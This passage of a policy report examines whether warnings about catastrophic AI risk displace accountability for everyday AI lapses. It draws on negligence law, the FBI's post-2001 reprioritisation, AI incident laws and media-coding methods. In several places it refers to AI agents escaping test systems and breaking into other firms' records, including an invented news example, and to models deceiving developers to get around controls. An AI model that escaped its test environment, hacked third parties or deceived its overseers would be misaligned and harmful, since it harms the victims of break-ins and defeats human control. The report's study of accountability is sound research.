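where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it, and *L* the loss if one happens. Suppose better monitoring would cost an AI company $1 million and prevent a break-in that would do $100 million of damage. If the chance of the break-in is 2 percent, the expected loss is $2 million and the company should pay for the monitoring. If the chance is 0.5 percent, the expected loss is $500,000 and it need not. Courts rarely calculate this so precisely, but an executive who has publicly called AI hard to control would have trouble defending the lower figure.

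AI developers can plausibly answer that they did not foresee what the system would do. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that AI systems can act in ways that are not "entirely foreseeable by their developers", which makes existing law harder to apply. A company could say that it expected trouble of some kind, but not an agent that would steal test answers from a data host. The more general the company's warning, the better this defence works, because a warning such as "AI could cause human extinction" is of little help in deciding which server to isolate.

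Narrower warnings are more damaging to the company. After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies signed a letter saying there was a "limited window" to prepare for widespread cyberattacks using AI. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* accused them of fighting safeguards at the same time. Whatever their motives, the signatories would struggle to call the next AI break-in a surprise. An internal test result or an unread alert would be more damaging still, because it would show what the company knew about a particular system. Florida's attorney general makes a similar argument in a June 2026 lawsuit, which alleges that OpenAI launched ChatGPT deceptively while disregarding safety warnings, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

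On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they want to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Critics call such warnings a distraction, but these campaigners are using them as evidence in court.

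But the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices rather than negligence, so a ruling might not settle what a company should have foreseen. It also asks the court to prevent future conduct. The plaintiffs could win without anyone at OpenAI explaining a missed alert, although they might obtain internal documents during the case.

No court appears to have ruled on the merits of the November suit by early December. Courts also do not appear to have decided whether an executive's general warning about AI makes a particular break-in foreseeable, or whether a developer is negligent when its agent hacks another company. No American jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products, which would make a company pay without proof of negligence. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues note that the European Union will apply strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026.

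In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer had received wrong information about bereavement discounts from the airline's chatbot. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected that argument and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The ruling does not bind American courts, and it concerned a wrong answer, which is a far more obvious risk of running a chatbot than a break-in is of testing an agent.

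If courts start to treat warnings as proof that a danger was foreseeable, company lawyers will have a reason to tell executives to stop issuing warnings. They might also prefer staff not to run tests that could produce awkward results. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, people rated the developer's ability to foresee the hacking at about 81 out of 100 when it had ignored its test results, but only 62 when it had never run the tests. Negligence law partly removes this incentive, because a developer that avoids finding out about a danger can still be liable if a reasonable company would have known. The participants seem to have reasoned similarly, since they blamed the developer at least as much for skipping the tests as for ignoring the results.

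## Staff, money and law: whether institutions trade one risk for another

People can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but an investigator who spends a week on a terrorism tip cannot spend that week on a fraud case. In any one year, agencies have a fixed number of trained investigators, foundations have a set budget, and legislatures have a limited number of days for debate. These institutions can therefore neglect a problem even when everyone who works there still considers it serious.

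The best evidence of an institution giving up one kind of work for another comes from the FBI.

### The FBI after September 2001

After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI made counter-terrorism its first priority. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Reprioritization Efforts* (2005) measured what happened to its other work. Between the fiscal years 2000 and 2004, the number of agents actually investigating traditional crimes, such as drug trafficking, robbery and fraud, fell by a third, from 6,664 to 4,474. The figures for white-collar crime show how the cuts worked:

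| | 2000 | 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents assigned to white-collar crime on paper | 2,460 | 2,342 | −5% |
| Agents actually working on it | 2,385 | 1,882 | −21% |
| White-collar cases opened | 19,893 | 11,901 | −40% |
| Financial-crime matters sent to federal prosecutors | 6,794 | 4,193 | −38% |
| Agents on bank fraud under $100,000 | 111 | 20 | −82% |
| Agents on bank fraud of $100,000 or more | 287 | 243 | −15% |

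The FBI's staffing plan took 118 positions from white-collar crime, but the number of agents doing that work fell by about 500. Headquarters had told field offices to address every terrorism matter, so they borrowed agents from other squads whenever a new matter came in.

The FBI gave up small cases first. In August 2002 it revised its dollar thresholds for investigating financial crimes. The seven field offices that the auditors visited opened 490 cases of bank fraud under $100,000 in 2000 and 44 in 2004. Meanwhile, the FBI put more agents on corporate fraud, its top priority among financial crimes, than it had before the attacks. Enron had collapsed in December 2001, and large accounting scandals were in the news. The most prominent kind of scrutiny of companies therefore increased despite the FBI's new priority after the attacks.

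No other agency took over the small cases. Federal agencies together sent prosecutors 1,701 fewer bank-fraud matters in 2004 than in 2000, and the FBI accounted for 1,700 of that drop. Yet in the auditors' survey of state and local police, 61 percent said the FBI's new priorities had not affected their white-collar investigations, and only 9 percent reported a negative effect. These findings are compatible because a fraud that no agency investigates adds to no one's workload, so few police departments would notice the missing cases.

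These totals can't show that the shift to terrorism caused the whole decline, or that fraudsters took advantage of it. *The Effectiveness of White‐Collar Crime Enforcement* (Trung Nguyen, 2021) examined both questions by comparing FBI field offices. Some offices moved much further towards counter-terrorism than others, and Nguyen used the size of the local Muslim population to measure how strongly the new priority would affect each area.

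The method is called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, fraud referrals fall from 100 a year to 60 at an office that shifted heavily towards terrorism, and from 100 to 85 at one that hardly shifted. A recession or a new guideline might explain the loss of 15 referrals at the second office. The first office lost 25 more than that, and those 25 are the estimated effect of the shift.

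Nguyen found that the offices that shifted most cut their white-collar referrals significantly more. Wire fraud, illegal insider trading and fraud within financial institutions then increased more in the areas those offices covered. The second result matters more for accountability because it suggests that some people commit offences when they expect less scrutiny. In a related study, Nguyen and Quoc H. Nguyen found that insider trading also increased at companies after the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, closed offices near them.

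The comparison assumes that the areas would have followed similar paths without the attacks. That may not be true, since the stock market crash of 2000 to 2002 probably affected big financial centres more than other places. White-collar crime is also hard to count. As *Corporate Crime and Punishment* points out, the American government does not measure the amount of corporate crime, so researchers have to rely on indirect signs. Still, the staffing records, the referrals and the comparison between offices all support the same conclusion.

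The trade-off was not automatic, and prosecutors and managers evidently had some choice about what to protect. New York's field office had 125 agents on financial crime in 2004, five more than in 2000, even though terrorists had attacked the city since then. The Phoenix office had 14, half as many as before.

Extra staff did not restore the old balance either. The FBI grew from 11,097 agents in 2001 to 13,812 in 2012, according to TRAC, a research centre that obtains government enforcement records. But TRAC's *Slump in FBI White Collar Crime Prosecutions* reports that in the 2013 fiscal year, white-collar prosecutions recommended by the FBI were running 45 percent below their level ten years earlier. Some of the fall must have other causes, because prosecutions had apparently begun to decline before 2003. Even so, a temporary shortage of agents cannot explain a decade-long decline.

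Political orders can move investigators to other work even without public fear of a catastrophe, as a more recent case shows. Bantz (2026), in *Feds' White Collar Crime Enforcement 'Retreat' Raises Alarms*, reported that the Trump administration had diverted about 25,000 federal agents to immigration enforcement in 2025. Investigations of tax schemes fell by 63 percent that year. A fall in investigations of AI companies would therefore not by itself show that extinction warnings were the cause.

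The FBI case is the best precedent for critics of catastrophic-risk warnings, but it depended on a direct order to the same agents who investigated fraud. No AI regulator is known to have received an order like that. If a regulator were ordered to pursue every report of a model escaping control, the FBI's experience suggests that the regulator's official budget for other work might hardly change. It would still investigate famous companies, but it would probably stop opening cases about small firms that told their customers late about a leak.

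### Terrorism and Hurricane Katrina

After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, many people blamed the slow federal response on the government's preoccupation with terrorism. Congress had placed FEMA, the federal disaster agency, inside the Department of Homeland Security, which it had created after the 2001 attacks. Twelve of the department's 15 planning scenarios were terrorist attacks, and one of the other three was a major hurricane.

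In July 2005, before the storm, Congress's auditors reported that most of the fire, police and other emergency services they interviewed did not think the new department's training and grants covered all kinds of disaster. Nearly three-quarters of the department's money for such services that year went through programmes explicitly focused on terrorism.

In July 2004, officials had also spent a week planning for a nearly identical disaster, a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam that flooded New Orleans. The Senate committee that investigated Katrina found that a shortage of money delayed the follow-up work, and the plans were still incomplete when Katrina hit 13 months later.

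This is weaker evidence of crowding out than the FBI figures. Much of the counter-terrorism money was new, so hurricane planners might not have received it even without the attacks. The auditors also noted that emergency services need many of the same abilities for a bombing and a flood. Radios, for example, are useful in both. The emphasis on terrorism may explain some of the confusion in the rescue, but the city flooded largely because its levees had design flaws that were older than the counter-terrorism programmes.

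Training and equipment that served both purposes suffered least from the change in priorities, while plans specific to hurricanes were more exposed to it. Isolating test systems and reporting incidents resemble the radios, whereas checking a hiring program for sex discrimination is more like the plan for New Orleans.

### The Texas City refinery

Attention to everyday harms can also hide the danger of a catastrophe. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while a faulty instrument showed the level falling and an alarm failed to sound.

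BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to review safety at its five American refineries. The panel's January 2007 report distinguished personal safety (accidents such as falls and vehicle collisions) from process safety (leaks, fires and explosions). BP had worked hard on personal safety, and its injury rates had improved. The panel concluded that managers had wrongly taken those rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable.

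The mistake is easy to make because a large refinery records injuries every month but may operate for decades without a major explosion. Managers can use the injury records to see whether a safety campaign is working, but they can't tell from years without an explosion whether the equipment is sound or dangerously worn. The panel therefore recommended that BP track earlier signs of trouble, such as overdue inspections.

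The panel's job was to review BP's safety culture, not to establish what caused the explosion, so its report alone doesn't prove that relying on injury figures led to the deaths. But the US Chemical Safety Board, which did investigate the causes, also criticised BP's reliance on injury rates and found that cost-cutting had also contributed. A company that is cutting maintenance spending has an obvious reason to prefer the statistic that makes it look safer.

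An AI company could repeat BP's mistake by reporting that its chatbot gives fewer offensive or false answers each year. That improvement would be welcome, but it would reveal almost nothing about whether an agent could escape a test system.

The Texas City case also suggests that attention to catastrophes need not compete with attention to operational lapses. The catastrophic risk there consisted of operational lapses, including a faulty instrument and an alarm that did not sound. Managers who had thought more about explosions would have had more reason to fix these faults. The same should hold for missed alerts at AI companies, if the people who fear a catastrophe have the authority to inspect those alerts.

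### Funding and attention since 2023

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, gathered some of the first evidence on whether extinction warnings had taken resources from work on present harms. Grunewald disclosed being closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics, and called each piece of evidence weak on its own.

In policy, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered present harms even though it followed months of extinction warnings. Members of Congress had introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. Britain's AI Safety Summit supported the critics' argument better, because three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to extinction. Its organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms.

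Grunewald also used Google data to estimate how searches about extinction from AI affected searches about other subjects, controlling for general interest in AI. When interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. Interest in copyright fell by about 0.3, and interest in "AI ethics" fell by about 0.1. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Grunewald assumed that nothing else influenced both kinds of search, but acknowledged that this was unrealistic.

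Money is a more direct measure of resources. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. Its grants to DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. However, Grunewald listed no renewal of the two-year, $1 million grant that the MacArthur Foundation gave DAIR in 2021, so DAIR's combined annual support from the two foundations' listed grants would have fallen. A handful of grants, which foundations may have planned months earlier, can rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a gradual loss.

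Later events support Grunewald's conclusion about money. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. In October 2025 a coalition of ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced a further $500 million over five years under the name Humanity AI. Foundations are clearly still interested in supporting work on AI and democracy, education or jobs. Funding for research on catastrophic risks may have grown faster, however, in which case the share going to present harms would have fallen even as the amount rose.

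The policy indicator has changed much more. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The revocation ended both the order's safety-testing requirements and its measures against discrimination. Both had advanced under Biden and lost ground under Trump, which is hard to reconcile with a simple competition between them.

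The focus of international summits also changed. The Paris summit of February 2025 gave much more time to investment and economic opportunity than Britain's had. Extinction was no longer at the top of the agenda, but present harms did not simply replace it.

### What the laws cover

Legislatures could crowd out accountability by passing laws on catastrophe instead of laws on ordinary failures, or by writing catastrophe laws that define a reportable incident so narrowly that most lapses don't count. California's experience offers little support for the first possibility and rather more for the second.

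In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

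Developers of the most powerful models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody and does modest damage would often fall outside these categories, and so might an unread alert, no matter how careless the company had been.

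SB 53 reaches lapses more effectively by holding large developers to their own plans. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if they break it. A company that promised to isolate its test systems and failed could face a penalty even if nobody was hurt. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on the plan's wording, which the company writes itself. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

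The European Union's AI Act uses a broader definition. A serious incident can be a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It can also be a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, including laws against discrimination, so a hiring program that rejects women could be reportable under the same provision as an AI system that injures a patient.

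| Law | Harm that must be reported | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving the most powerful models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest disruptions |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |

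Under the European rules, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a duty to report since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, was due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems, in most cases to as late as December 2027.

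The proposal delayed protections against everyday harms but left the rules for the most powerful models, which protect against catastrophe, on schedule. The Commission said it proposed the delay because the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and businesses had also complained about the cost. Although the result looks like crowding out, neither explanation involves fear of extinction.

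US legislatures have continued to pass laws on present harms alongside laws on catastrophe. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. Users harmed by a violation can sue. Congress had passed no law on catastrophic AI risk, but in 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate deepfakes within 48 hours of a valid request. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, September 2026) reported that state legislatures were concentrating on chatbots and automated decisions.

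In these places, laws on catastrophic risk have so far added to laws on ordinary harms rather than replacing them. Some bills on ordinary harms did fail. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed one that would have limited employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers, but he objected that it was too broad, not that the state had more urgent dangers to address. Without access to the legislature's private negotiations, we cannot know whether the effort spent on SB 53 kept some other bill from being written.

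Laws on ordinary harms face a more visible threat from federal policy. In 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, then postponed its start to June 2026. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the FTC, in a proposed policy statement, warned that companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws like Colorado's risk deceiving consumers. A company trying to correct a biased model would then have to worry about both the state and the FTC. The FTC's objection is to state regulation of AI outputs, and it does not depend on concern about extinction from AI.

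### Britain renames its institute

The British government made the clearest official decision to put some AI risks ahead of others. It had set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models, and the institute's early work covered effects on society as well as misuse and loss of control. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on the most serious risks, including the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

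This is competing-risk framing applied to a budget. A researcher at the institute who wanted to study discrimination now faced an official statement against it, and work on bias there presumably became harder to fund. Critics can fairly cite this as a case in which concern about severe risks displaced concern about a present harm.

They should be more careful about what caused the name change. Kyle announced it three days after the American vice president, JD Vance, attacked heavy regulation of AI at the Paris summit, where Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration. "Bias" and "freedom of speech" had become contentious in American politics, and Britain wanted American investment. The new name also gave more prominence to crime and national security than to extinction. Those crimes include fraud and child abuse, which are already happening, so the government was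 partly choosing some present harms over others.

The institute could still contribute to operational accountability, since experts on cyberattacks are well qualified to judge whether a company isolated its test systems. However, it has no legal power to make a company explain a lapse, and its new name did not change that. A better measure of crowding out would be how many of its staff worked on bias before and after February 2025, because the FBI audit showed that a formal plan can reveal little about what people do.

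### The White House accord and binding rules

The White House accord of September 2026 could only have displaced future binding federal rules, because none existed yet. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), President Trump had signed an order in June that explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing of new AI models. Some people involved had wanted compulsory testing before release, but the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser, secured a voluntary arrangement. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported in August that the administration and the leading companies had agreed on a voluntary framework for government reviews, and that officials did not plan to publish the framework.

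The accord improved on that framework in at least one respect, because the public could read it. The six companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to review the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord's statement that it "may make sense to codify" these steps into law over time. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had circulated an early version of the commitments to the other chief executives, which makes the companies' acceptance of the terms unsurprising.

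The accord may still have made a law less likely, much as the nudge weakened support for the carbon tax. Duball described the accord as a stopgap while Congress was deadlocked, and a legislator who wants to avoid a difficult vote can now point to the companies' promises. But Trump already opposed federal legislation, and Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. The accord therefore probably reduced the chance of a law only slightly. California's attorney general still subpoenaed OpenAI within days of the accord.

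The administration announced no means of enforcement, but Zweifel-Keegan argued that the FTC could enforce the commitments. American law forbids deceptive business practices, and breaking a public promise may count as deception even if no law required the promise. The FTC has long used this approach against companies that broke their own privacy policies. A first case usually ends with an order to behave differently, and large fines tend to follow only if the company violates the order. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of a 2012 order.

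This works best for specific promises. The FTC would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the word used in the accord. In early December the companies accepted dates that are much easier to check, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Have staff of its own watching over the safety of its models |
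| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a schedule for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is complying |

A company that has no auditor on 1 January will clearly have broken its commitment. But the companies only have to "aim" to hold the board meeting, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the deadlines covers notifying the victims of a break-in or publishing an account of what went wrong. The board committee that reviews compliance is also part of the company it reviews, so it is a weak forum in Bovens's sense unless outsiders can see its conclusions.

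The FTC's willingness to act is doubtful too. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the dates with the companies. He will know what they promised, but he would have to bring a case over an arrangement he helped to run. According to Duball, Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of the most advanced models. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under Biden, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). She pointed out that Ferguson has said the president alone decides what the agency does.

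The commitments are therefore enforceable in principle, mainly against a company that misses a date or lies about meeting one. It would be much harder to pursue a company that hires an auditor on time but gives it little access and ignores the audit report.

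## What the evidence predicts for coverage of AI incidents

The research on climate worry, disaster news and the FBI supports five predictions about how the public, the press and regulators will respond to AI incidents while extinction warnings are in the news. The percentages are rough judgements of how likely each prediction is to be right.

| Prediction | Confidence | Result that would refute it |
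|---|---|---|
| Public concern about present harms stays level when extinction warnings rise | 85% | People's ratings of present harms fall by more than 0.1 standard deviations after a surge in warnings |
| Unrelated, undramatic failures lose share of AI coverage in weeks dominated by warnings | 90% | Their share holds steady or rises |
| Lapses that seem to confirm a catastrophic danger gain coverage | 75% | They receive no more stories after a warning than similar lapses did before it |
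| Reports that make the AI system the actor draw less blame to the company than reports that name decisions and staff | 60% | Readers of both kinds of report blame the company equally |
| Agencies with fixed staff shift cases towards the new danger, while agencies with new mandates add cases | 70% | An agency with fixed staff takes on the new cases without dropping old ones, or an agency with a new mandate and new money drops them anyway |

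Warnings about catastrophic AI risk probably won't change how concerned people are about present harms. The pandemic hardly lowered concern about climate change, and headlines about extinction had no consistent effect on how people rated present harms. The main doubt is whether years of warnings would have more effect than one set of headlines. A fair test would follow the same people over time and have them rate each danger separately.

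After a warning about catastrophic risk, unrelated AI failures will almost certainly make up a smaller share of AI coverage, because stories about the warning add to the total. The number of stories about these failures may also fall, but the odds of that are closer to even. The stories most likely to be dropped are those that editors would run only on a slow news day, such as one about a benefits office whose software wrongly rejects 300 claims.

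A lapse that resembles the catastrophe people have been warned about should get more coverage, as disasters did when American networks had just covered one of the same type. But the extra articles may focus on the danger and hardly mention what the company did wrong, so a test should count only articles that describe the lapse. The people judging resemblance should not know how much coverage each lapse received, or they will tend to see a resemblance in the famous ones.

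The evidence on blame is the most mixed. Freire and colleagues worry that companies could escape blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent", but also say the effects of human-like framing still need controlled research. Hou and colleagues concluded that readers may respond more to the substance of a text than to human-like wording. If so, naming the decisions behind a failure would probably affect readers more than changing the verbs used to describe it.

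Technical detail may even draw blame away from people. One of Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking stories described the AI as a language model and a separate tool that carried out its plans. Average blame for the human user was 28 out of 100, compared with 50 when the story described a single AI, although the user did the same thing in both. The two scores come from separate experiments, so differences between the participants may explain some of the gap. The story also concerned a user rather than a company, which is another reason for only modest confidence in this prediction.

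The prediction about agencies rests mainly on the FBI's shift to counter-terrorism, and it applies only to agencies that are ordered to put the new danger first. A funded mandate should add cases, but a regulator that receives new duties and no new investigators would probably have to move staff off existing work, as the FBI did. Researchers should check staff hours and cases opened rather than official staffing plans.

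### Content analyses of AI news

News coverage of AI mentions existential risk less often than the debate about it might suggest. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o identified 16,312 that reported a negative effect of AI. About 7 percent of these, or less than 3 percent of the whole collection, mentioned existential risks, while 51 percent of them mentioned risks to society such as job losses and election misinformation. However, the predictions concern the few weeks when existential risk may have dominated coverage, which an average over nearly three years can hide.

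The figures also depend on how well GPT-4o sorted the articles. Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 summaries by hand and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4o then labelled the same summaries and scored 0.60 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of true cases found with the share of labels that are correct. Allaham and colleagues reported only the six categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70 percent of the cases. They left out failures of AI systems themselves, the category closest to operational lapses.

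The same researchers got better results from the model in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which covers 12,385 articles from six countries. They used seven broad categories, and GPT-4o scored 0.90 against 300 examples they had labelled by hand. A fifth of the American articles mentioned the safety, failures or limitations of AI systems. This category includes both operational failures and catastrophic risks, the two subjects that critics say compete, so it can't measure attention to operational failures alone. Left-leaning American outlets tended to report weak safeguards, such as easily broken guardrails on ChatGPT, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control.

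Both collections also lack many paywalled articles. For the six-country analysis, the researchers could retrieve only 17.5 percent of the articles they identified. Newspapers that can afford long investigations often charge their readers, so the collections probably miss much of the reporting that exposes lapses.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined AI coverage in three leading American dailies and found more emphasis on everyday uses and current effects than on speculative futures. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. Whom reporters interview may therefore affect how much scrutiny a company gets, even in articles that never mention extinction.

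*Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) looks at whom The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal held responsible for creating ethical problems with AI, and whom they held responsible for solving them. The distinction is useful because a reporter can blame a company for a breach and look to Congress to prevent the next one.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), an analysis of 5,846 articles, found that expressions treating AI as an agent, such as "AI said", became markedly more frequent after ChatGPT's release. But *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, which draws on 18,032 articles from 15 outlets, found that wording that attributes a human-like mind to AI was not dominant. Its use varied more between outlets than between regions. Some writers used it to criticise AI, so researchers coding news articles should not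 assume that a reporter who writes "the agent decided" is taking the company's side.

A reporter can also avoid describing AI as a rogue agent and still leave out everyone who made a decision. In the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, João Magalhães argued that journalists had served the interests of big technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable. The sentence "AI is transforming hospitals," for example, leaves out the hospital manager who bought the software.

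### The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor

Researchers who want a list of AI failures usually turn to one of two databases. Sean McGregor started one, the AI Incident Database, modeling it on the records airlines use to learn from crashes. Anyone can submit a published report of an alleged harm or near miss involving AI, and editors review it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the collection when it had more than 750 incidents. By March 2025, it had 962.

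Aviation databases draw on specialist investigators, whereas the AI Incident Database relies mostly on journalists. According to an analysis the database published, political bias, conflicts of interest and beliefs about what readers want can affect which incidents become news.

The number of reports in the database is also a poor guide to how much attention an incident received. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined its 4,743 reports and found between 1 and 58 for each incident. Often one contributor had submitted many of the reports on an incident. One such contributor told the researchers that the search ended when new articles stopped adding anything interesting or when time ran out.

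Richards and colleagues also found that a response was no more likely when there was an identifiable company to blame. The same organisation had built and deployed the AI system in 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of the 48 incidents with a tagged response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of them deepfakes, made up 9 percent of the database and 29 percent of incidents with a response. Victims, schools and legislators had responded to these because there was nobody else to do it. Only five of the 163 reports that editors had tagged as responses were official statements from a developer or deployer. More coverage of a lapse, even coverage that names the company, may therefore produce no explanation.

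The OECD's monitor is automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the company Event Registry processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI's models then sort the events that involve AI into incidents and hazards. An incident is an event in which AI leads to harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment, and a hazard is one in which it plausibly could.

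Under this definition, a warning can become an entry, as Jacob Coxon's resignation did. The OECD's monitor, *AIM*, had about 19,500 entries in early December 2026. Of the first 17 listed for 1 December, six were hazards, and five of those were warnings or forecasts. One was a former OpenAI researcher's prediction that superintelligent AI could wipe up to $500 trillion off the value of global assets. More warnings therefore mean more entries even if AI failures don't increase, so tests of the distraction argument should exclude hazards.

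Excluding them would still leave some errors. The same break-ins at the Canadian government apparently appeared twice in that day's entries, once separately and once combined with a British test on a simulated network.

The monitor's four-day limit on adding articles to an event is a greater problem for studying accountability. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events, and investigative reporting usually takes longer than four days. For example, the New York Times' report on dismissed safety warnings at OpenAI came about two months after the Hugging Face breach became public.

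Trends in either database are easy to misread. TIME reported that recorded cases of AI misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while malicious uses of AI had increased eightfold since 2022. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides the OECD's records into 14 themes and also finds that some gained share while others lost it. The fall in discrimination cases could be presented as crowding out, but reporters may have stopped finding such cases new, or companies may have fixed some of the software. The OECD (2026) found that the number of incidents was rising while their rate relative to all AI events was stable, so the trend also depends on whether incidents are measured by count or by share.

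Both databases leave out failures that journalists never reported. If editors drop undramatic failures in weeks dominated by warnings, those failures will be missing from the databases too, and a researcher who compares the databases with the news won't detect the omission.

### Coding lapses, remedies and catastrophe

A better study would start with failures that companies had to report to an authority, whether or not the press covered them. Several American states publish the data-breach notices that companies file. Court records could supply more cases, as could the incident reports that California and the European Union require, if officials release them. Researchers would treat each failure as one unit of analysis, count the articles about it in the first week and over the next two months, and code each article.

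Two wordings of an invented news item show how the coding would work. The first makes the AI system the actor:

> An AI agent escaped from a test at Larch Systems on Tuesday and broke into a hospital supplier's records. Experts said the break-in showed how humanity could lose control of AI.

The second names what the company did:

> Larch Systems left a test computer connected to the internet on Tuesday, and an AI agent used it to break into a hospital supplier's records. Managers had switched off overnight monitoring in May. The supplier wants the state attorney general to investigate. Experts said the break-in showed how humanity could lose control of AI.

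| Code | Question for the coder | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named actor | Who acts in the sentence that describes the failure? | AI system | Company and AI system |
| Named lapse | What avoidable act or omission does the writer identify? | None | Open internet connection, monitoring switched off |
| Remedy demanded | What does anyone ask for, and from whom? | None | Investigation by the attorney general |
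| Catastrophic reference | Does the writer mention mass death, loss of human control or extinction? | Yes | Yes |

A researcher who coded only the catastrophic reference would code the two items identically. The items could also be used in an experiment on blame, but the second has different grammar and contains more facts. A third version should therefore keep "escaped" and add the managers' decision, to show which difference changes readers' judgements.

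At least two people should code a few hundred articles independently. The percentage on which they agree is misleading for rare codes. If each coder marked a random 7 percent of articles as catastrophic, they would still agree on 87 percent, mostly because both would usually answer no. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

*alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)*

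In the example, chance alone produces disagreement on 13 percent of articles. Coders who disagreed that often would score zero, while coders who disagreed on 2 percent would score about 0.85. Researchers usually want at least 0.80. A language model could then code the remaining articles if the researchers checked its accuracy on each code separately, because a good average could hide poor results on lapses.

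### Comparing coverage before and after a sudden warning

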